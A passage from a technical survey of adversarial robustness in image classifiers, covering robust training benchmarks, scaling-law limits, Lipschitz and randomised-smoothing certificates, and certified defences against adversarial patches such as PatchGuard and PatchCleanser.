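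Some designers have instead penalised curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes around an image. On the late-2020 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 network with a curvature penalty had 38.50% robust accuracy, and one trained on single-step attacks had 43.21%. Both classified about 83% of unaltered images correctly. A method that trained the gradients to resemble natural images had only 0.26% robust accuracy.

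A penalty on departures from linearity did much better, reaching 52.81% on a larger network. But this method searches within the budget for the point where the linear approximation is worst, so it has much in common with adversarial training.

### Current scores

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust network for each test:

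| Test images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest networks in the collection date from 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step that designers added to all four in the table after adversarial training. The step replaces an internal feature's value with the feature's average over the training images when the difference between the two is within a cut-off. If the average is 2 and the cut-off is 0.2, a value of 2.15 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. A perturbation that only moves the feature from 2 to 2.15 therefore has no effect on later layers.

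The gain seems small, since a CIFAR-10 network of the same design reached 73.71% without the step. Replacing a range of values with one number also flattens the gradient over that range, much as rounding does. An adaptive attack on this step would therefore test the gain better than AutoAttack alone.

Larger networks trained on more images have done better on ImageNet. Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report beating earlier records by 11.4 points with a per-pixel budget, 14.2 with a Euclidean budget and 12.9 with a budget on the sum of the changes. They trained on a collection of more than a billion web images, and their best result with a per-pixel budget was about 71%. To save computation, they trained lightly at first and left the intensive training for the end. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic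 Data*, report 71.54% under AutoAttack. Almost all the ImageNet networks in Bunzel's collection used no extra images, so the difference from 62.12% doesn't reflect the training method alone.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether some synthetic images resemble the CIFAR-10 test images so closely that they inflate the scores. If they do, part of the progress on the leaderboard might not carry over to new photographs.

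### How far more computation can help

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still so far below 100%. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

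$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The other values come from the fit, and $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains.

With high-quality images, the number of weights and the number of images should increase at about the same rate, according to the formula. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

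With more computation, they reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. They trained this network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 300 million different synthetic ones, using one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because a ten-step attack makes each round require about nine times as much computation.

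The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. This estimate is very rough because it extends the formula to about a billion times the compute of their largest training run. It also assumes that training methods don't improve.

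### What people saw in the remaining errors

To find out what limits the score, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

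The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if one person gave the correct label with high confidence, or if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) gave it. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy rises to 96.46%.

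The agreement between the two limits is suggestive, but the estimate of human performance is weak because it rests on three researchers who knew the purpose of the study. The images they saw were also computed to mislead the network, and images computed to mislead people might lower human accuracy further.

An attacker can usually fool an ordinary network with a faint pattern that people can't interpret. The invalid images show that fooling this adversarially trained network sometimes required drawing something that people also took for the wrong object. This is probably easier in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, than in a large photograph.

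### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared the two and found that robust networks were less accurate on these images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget, 4.0 with the Euclidean budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include only robust networks for which the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design is known.

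The paper's wider comparison, which substitutes similar designs where necessary, is less reliable. It gives a gap of 20.21 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which implies that an ordinary network would reach 95.34% on CIFAR-100. But 95.34% is the figure the paper uses for the substitute design on CIFAR-10.

Researchers disagree about whether training for robustness must reduce accuracy. Bunzel reports that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued on theoretical grounds that the loss is inherent and not just a result of poor training. Pang and colleagues (2022) argued that robustness and accuracy could be compatible under a better definition of robustness.

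The earlier example with a robust number $u$ and a fragile number $v$ shows how both can be right. Suppose that an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for unaltered images and the best one for attacked images:

| Score | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| $u+10v$ | 92% | 44% |
| $u$ alone | 84% | 79% |

No choice of weights achieves both 92% and 79%, because $v$ adds real information that the attacker can reverse. But if the standard deviation of $u$ were 0.3 instead of 1, $u$ alone would be right more than 99% of the time, with or without an attack. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the images contain enough evidence that survives the attack.

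Adversarial training apparently doesn't have to reduce accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it lowered the error rate on them from 0.94% to 0.84%. People can classify most attacked photographs correctly, which suggests that when adversarial training reduces accuracy on photographs, at least part of the loss comes from the way networks learn.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 classified an average of 62.56% of these images correctly, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%.

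Some loss of accuracy may remain at larger perturbation budgets. If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same altered picture, no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that the usual CIFAR-10 budget is sometimes large enough for this to happen.

### A safe distance from a limit on slope

A network's true robust accuracy can be lower than its accuracy under AutoAttack, because a stronger attack might find more errors. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true value. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true value lies between these two measurements for a given network and perturbation budget.

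One way to obtain a proof is to limit how fast the margin can change. A Lipschitz bound is a number $K$ such that, for every image $x$ and every perturbation $\delta$,

$$|m(x+\delta)-m(x)|\le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $m$ is the margin of the correct class over another class. If the margin is positive, a perturbation can reduce it to no less than $m(x)-K\|\delta\|_2$. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

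$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{K}$$

With a margin of 3 and a bound of $K = 2$, the safe radius is 1.5. If there are more than two classes, the safe radius is the smallest one over all the wrong classes. For a linear classifier, $K$ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and $K$ by 100.

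Finding a small enough $K$ is difficult. Computing the smallest valid bound for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers is simpler, but the result can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true bound is 1, but the product of their separate bounds is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

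*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building the network from steps that never increase distances. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Its non-linear step takes the absolute value of some features. Each layer then has a bound of 1, so the product of the bounds is also 1.

Sliding filters don't fit this design well. Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a filter on a single grid preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Hu and colleagues therefore shift some of the features by one cell and use the orthogonal matrices to combine them.

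The table gives their best certified accuracies. The columns on the right show the radius, which is the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation that the proof covers. The team trained the CIFAR networks, which have 512 million weights, on additional synthetic images. The ImageNet networks have two billion weights, and the team trained a separate one for each radius.

| Test images | Unaltered | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) | 1 |
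|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, larger radius | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation about twelve times as long, with length 1.74.

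Obtaining proofs also still means giving up a lot of accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network under attack kept 87.28% accuracy at a perturbation length of 0.5, while the best proof in the table covers 55.8% of images at 0.42. The two figures come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either one.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier without examining its layers. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies them, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can change the label of an individual copy, but it can change each label's share of the votes only gradually.

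Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can move the image before another class could win:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The number $p_A$ is a lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

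Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the label "submarine". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 99.3%, so any other label has at most 0.7%. The formula gives

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.46+2.46)=1.23$$

If the lower limit were 90% instead, the radius would be 0.64. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would increase it only to about 1.9. The guarantee is probabilistic because a program can only estimate the true shares from a sample.

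This method is also a form of the Lipschitz argument. However irregular the original classifier is, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Stronger noise lowers this limit but also makes objects harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes a pixel value by half its range.

The classifier must therefore learn to recognise noisy images, or another model must remove the noise first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove it and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The Lipschitz networks in the table have much lower certified accuracy on ImageNet, but they run only once per image and their guarantees don't depend on sampling.

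### Why a patch escapes these defences

A proof for perturbations up to a length of 1 doesn't cover a patch. The 42 × 42 square in the earlier comparison of budgets had a length of 36.4, about thirty times the radius in the smoothing example. Training with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 also doesn't directly prepare the network for a patch that changes pixels by half their range or more.

Training against faint changes could make a classifier more vulnerable to a patch. For a linear classifier, the per-pixel version penalises the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier worked example, this sum was about 2,700 for the even weights and 380 for the concentrated ones, so the penalty favours the concentrated weights if both sets fit the images equally well. But concentrating the weights made the classifier about seven times as sensitive to a patch over the heavily weighted pixels. In MNIST experiments,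 Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training made the network's weights much more localised, but they did not test patches.

Results for other kinds of budget also suggest that protection is specific to the attack. *Auto-ART* reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points over ten robust CIFAR-10 networks. This presumably means their accuracy was that much lower when the attacker could choose among several kinds of budget.

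Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing against three well-known physical attacks, including stickers on stop signs, and found that both defences gave very little protection.

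## Defences built for patches

A patch attacker can set a few pixels to any value but cannot change the rest of the picture. The first patch defences tried to find the altered region and clean it. Later ones assume that the patch could be anywhere and limit how much any one region can influence the label, which makes it possible to prove robustness to patches.

### Filters that look for the patch

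Digital watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, uses input gradients to look for the patch. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the loss, finds regions where large values cluster, and masks those regions before the network classifies the image. According to *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), Hayes reported 63% accuracy on 400 ImageNet images with 42 × 42 patches.

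Naseer and colleagues proposed a filter called local gradient smoothing. Despite the name, it doesn't use the network's gradients. It measures how sharply the picture changes from one pixel to the next, because patches tend to look like dense noise. The filter divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and in the blocks with the sharpest changes it replaces each pixel value $x$ with

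$$\hat{x}=x\,(1-\lambda g)$$

Here $g$ is the sharpness of the change at that pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ sets the filter's strength. The filter caps λg at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel value of 0.8 falls to 0.62 if $g$ is 0.1, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested several filters in their rerun of the LaVAN attack on Inception v3. The attack took no account of the filters. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the network classified correctly:

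| Filter | No patch | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Median filter | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 70.0 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.0 |

Watermarking did better on patched photographs than on normal ones. In a normal photograph, the largest gradients tend to lie on the object the network has to recognise, so the filter hides that object.

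### Attacks that include the filter

Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the filters. Like the 2018 attacks on clean-up steps, it treated each filter as leaving the image unchanged during backpropagation. The attack produced its target class on 88% of 1,000 photographs without a defence, 25.6% with watermarking and 18% with gradient smoothing.

That approximation works best when a filter's output resembles its input, whereas gradient smoothing turns much of the patch black. An attack that ignores this may keep adding contrast that the filter then removes. Chiang and colleagues computed the gradient through the smoothing step itself, so their search could find patterns that survive it. For watermarking, the simpler approximation was enough. They used the same networks as the original papers and placed patches only in the corners. The table gives the accuracy of the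 defended networks:

| Filter and attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing, attack ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing, attack includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking, attack ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking, attack includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, while Naseer and colleagues counted only the label the attacker had chosen. This may explain part of the difference between their results. Neither filter offers much protection against an attacker who knows about it.

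Newer filters have had similar trouble. *IAP* (2025) describes patches that are hard to see and reports high success rates against six patch defences, including watermarking. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past many defences but left PAD largely unaffected. A diffusion-based defence also resisted these attacks better than some others, which the paper attributes to randomness that complicates the attacker's search. Random steps protected earlier defences only until attackers averaged over them, so this result is weak evidence of lasting robustness.

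### Training on patches, and a first proof

Designers can also apply adversarial training to patches. The attack step in the training loop pastes a patch into the picture and searches for its most damaging pixel values. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) also optimised the patch's location. A 32 × 32 pixel patch fits into a 224 × 224 picture in 37,249 positions, and a network trained only on patches in one corner may remain vulnerable everywhere else. As with faint perturbations, this training does not prove that the network will resist every attack.

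Chiang and colleagues proposed the first provable defence against patches. For a given patch position, they let each pixel value under the patch vary from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each internal feature could take.

Suppose a filter computes $2x_1-3x_2+1$. The input $x_1$ is outside the patch and equals 0.5, while $x_2$ is inside it and can take any value from 0 to 1. The result therefore lies between −1 and 2, and after the non-linear step between 0 and 2. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no patch in that position can change the label. The program repeats the calculation for every position.

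These ranges are valid but often much too wide. If one feature equals $x_2$ and another equals $-x_2$, their sum is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow. In a later comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the method certified 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, with 47.8% accuracy on unaltered images. The method took too much computation to run on ImageNet.

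### Limiting a region's evidence

The measurements in PatchGuard suggested that ordinary networks have two weaknesses, large receptive fields and plain averaging, and Xiang and colleagues designed their defence to remove both.

For the first, they used BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which many of the 3 × 3 filters become 1 × 1 filters. This shrinks the receptive field from 483 × 483 pixels to 17 × 17, so a patch affects only the cells near it. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide and the centres of neighbouring fields $s$ pixels apart, the affected cells fit into a window with a side of

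$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

cells. With a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and a spacing of 8, the window measures 6 × 6 cells. In an ordinary ResNet-50, it would cover the entire grid.

To deal with the second weakness, the defence masks part of the evidence before adding up the rest. It first sets negative local logits to zero, so that an attacker can't cancel the evidence for the correct class with one hugely negative value. Then, for each class, it leaves out the window with the most evidence for that class and adds up what remains. The label is the class with the highest total.

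In this invented example the grid has nine cells and a patch can affect only one of them, the one at the bottom right. The first number in each cell is the evidence for "submarine" and the second the evidence for "bonnet":

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 40 |

Plain averaging gives 2.9 for "submarine" and 5 for "bonnet", so the label is wrong. Masking removes the central cell, which adds 5 to the total for "submarine" and 40 to the total for "bonnet". The remaining totals are 21 for "submarine" and 5 for "bonnet", so the label is correct.

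A subtler patch would not help the attacker. Let $t$ be the evidence for "bonnet" outside the patched window and $e$ the evidence inside it. The defence removes the window with the most evidence, and the patched window is one of the candidates, so it removes at least $e$. The remaining evidence for "bonnet" therefore never exceeds $t$, whatever the value of $e$.

The attacker can also erase the evidence for the correct class under the patch, and the defence then removes another window of that class by mistake. Let $s_c$ and $b_c$ be the evidence in cell $c$ of the unpatched picture for the correct class and for a wrong one. The label is safe if, for every window $W$ that a patch could affect and every wrong class,

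$$\sum_{c\notin W}s_c-\max_{V}\sum_{c\in V\setminus W}s_c\;>\;\sum_{c\notin W}b_c$$

where $V$ stands for the window that the defence removes. Suppose that the bottom right cell held 2 and 1 before the attack. The left side is then at least 19 for every position of the patch, and the right side is at most 6, so the defence is certain to label this picture "submarine".

On ImageNet, against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of pictures and classified 54.6% of unaltered ones correctly. On the ten easy classes of ImageNette, the figures were 86.7% and 95.0%. The small receptive fields explain part of the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, because a network whose receptive fields are only 17 pixels wide can recognise fur but not the outline of a dog. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without any defence, BagNet classified 67.3% of pictures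 correctly and ResNet-50 80.1%.

### Votes from strips and blocks

A designer can also limit a region's influence by giving each part of the picture one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) adapted randomised smoothing to do this in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their program shows the classifier one narrow strip or small block at a time instead of adding random noise, and the most common label wins. It uses every position rather than a random sample, so the vote count is exact.

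A strip's vote can change only if the strip touches the patch. A picture 299 pixels wide has 275 possible strips that are 25 pixels wide, and a patch 42 pixels wide touches at most 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of them. Each changed vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, cutting the lead by two, so a lead of more than 132 votes is safe. If "submarine" has 230 votes and "bonnet" has 40, the worst patch leaves "submarine" ahead 164 to 106.

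Extreme pixel values in the patch make no difference, since each strip still has only one vote. But a strip often doesn't show enough of the object to identify it. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, the method had 44.4% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and certified 14.0% of them against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Vision transformers are more accurate when much of the picture is hidden. Smoothed ViT, which uses one to classify the strips, had 73.2% accuracy and certified 38.2%.

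### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides one region of the picture at a time and checks whether the label changes, so the classifier still sees nearly the whole picture. The defence works with any classifier. It starts from a set of masks arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

1. Apply each mask in turn to the received picture and classify every result.
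2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each masked picture whose label differs from the most common one. Apply every mask again, on top of the first, and classify the results.
4. If all the labels from one such second round agree with the label of the masked picture it started from, return that label.
5. If no second round is unanimous, return the most common label from the first round.

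A majority vote after one round of masking would usually pick the wrong label. If only one of 36 masks covers the patch, 35 of the masked pictures might be labelled "bonnet" and only one "submarine". The second round reveals which label is correct. If the first mask hid the patch, the label stays "submarine" under every second mask. Otherwise, one of the second masks covers the patch, and that picture is no longer labelled "bonnet".

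The proof requires the classifier to label the unpatched picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. If it holds, the defence can't return a wrong label at any of its three exits:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch and the result is then correct.
- A second round can't agree on a wrong label either, for the same reason.
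- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority. The picture whose first mask covers the patch would have a minority label, and its second round would be unanimous, so the defence would already have returned the correct label.

This argument holds whatever the patch contains, because the decisive views include none of its pixels. So it also covers network-domain patches, such as the one in the submarine image.

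The masks have to be larger than the patch, or the defence would need tens of thousands of them. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each side, the masks move in steps of $\lceil (n-p+1)/k\rceil$ pixels, and each is $p-1$ pixels wider than one step. With $n=224$, $p=32$ and $k=6$, the step is 33 pixels, and the 36 masks measure 64 × 64 pixels each. Two masks can hide about 16% of the picture. To certify a picture, the classifier must label it correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs.

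The classifier must therefore be trained on partly hidden pictures. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs with two large masks at random positions. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, instead searched for the most harmful mask in each of the two rounds and trained with those masks.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how much training with masks matters. It tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of signs with a 2.4% patch. The defence certified only 1.7% of pictures with one ordinarily trained network and 4.8% with another. After the networks were trained with masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%.

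Certificates are cautious, so an attacker cannot necessarily exploit a picture that lacks one. In the same experiment, the network with 1.7% certified accuracy still classified 72.8% of pictures correctly under an actual attack. That attack targeted the undefended network, so a better one might do more damage.

### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues compared these defences against one 32 × 32 patch anywhere on a 224 × 224 picture, which is about 2% of the pixels. ECViT is another voting method with vision transformers. Clipped BagNet is an older defence that limits the evidence from each cell. The last column gives the number of pictures that each defence processed per second on the same graphics card:

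| Defence | Unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| Votes from strips, ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| PatchCURE, fast version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
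| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The original PatchCleanser paper gives slightly higher figures, 83.9% and 62.1%, because its network had trained on additional images.

PatchCleanser loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures but makes classification about 90 times slower, because the network has to run again for every mask. PatchCURE reduces this slowdown by applying the masks inside the network. Its first layers have small receptive fields and run only once, and only the later layers run again for each mask in the two rounds of masking. In the fast version, the later layers are just the averaging step and the last layer of weights. This version saves nearly all the extra time but lowers certified accuracy by about 17 points, because the early layers can't combine information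 from distant parts of the picture.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Among newer papers, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5% against a 2% patch, and it reports 84.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The defence uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover the patch. If the labels for the masked pictures disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

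This rule doesn't appear to guarantee the correct label. Suppose six of 30 masks cover the patch, and those six views give "submarine". If the other 24 all give "bonnet", the rule correctly picks "submarine". But if one of the 24 also gives "submarine", perhaps because its mask hides half the patch, "submarine" appears seven times. No class then appears exactly six times, so the rule picks the majority label, "bonnet". The paper's theorems establish how many masks it takes to cover the patch, but they don't prove that the vote gives the correct label. The 75.5% may therefore measure how often a classifier stays correct under single masks, which is a weaker condition than staying correct under two.

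The gain in speed is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that their method needs only one pass through the mask set, whereas PatchCleanser may need a second set of masks for each mask in the first. But their masks for a 2% patch are 48 pixels wide, so the paper's formula requires 1,176 of them, while PatchCleanser can stop after 36 when the labels agree.

*MRCert* (2026) still treats PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defences. The best result here with a sound proof is therefore still a certified accuracy of about 62%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the guarantee to a new task by adapting PatchCleanser to classifiers that can give one picture several labels.

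Some defences guarantee only a warning that a patch is present, not recovery of the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies this kind of guarantee. Researchers also commonly use 32-pixel patches on ImageNet for it. An attacker can still disable such a system by triggering the warning every time, which matters if nobody is there to take over.

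### What the guarantees assume

The ImageNet figures apply to one square patch of limited size. The submarine patch would just qualify, since it is 42 pixels wide in a 299-pixel image, about the same proportion as the limit of 32 pixels in 224. It is harder to set a maximum size for a sticker on a real sign, because the sticker takes up more of the picture as the camera approaches. A designer can allow for a larger patch, but then has to use larger masks, which hide more of the object.

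The proofs depend on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip of 16 × 64 pixels has the same area as a 32 × 32 square, but it would stick out of most of the 64 × 64 masks. A proof for the square does apply to any shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues point out. The proofs also don't apply if the attacker adds a faint perturbation to the rest of the picture, because masking the patch no longer leaves a clean image.

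Xiang and colleagues describe how to adapt PatchCleanser to several patches or a set of shapes, but the computation required rises quickly. To hide two separate patches, the defence needs pairs of masks instead of single masks. Proving robustness then requires checking every combination of up to four masks, which for the 36 masks in the example means 66,711 combinations instead of 666.

A certificate also requires the correct label and the unpatched picture, so a designer can compute it only for test images. The defence can label a new picture from a camera but can't determine whether the guarantee covers that picture.
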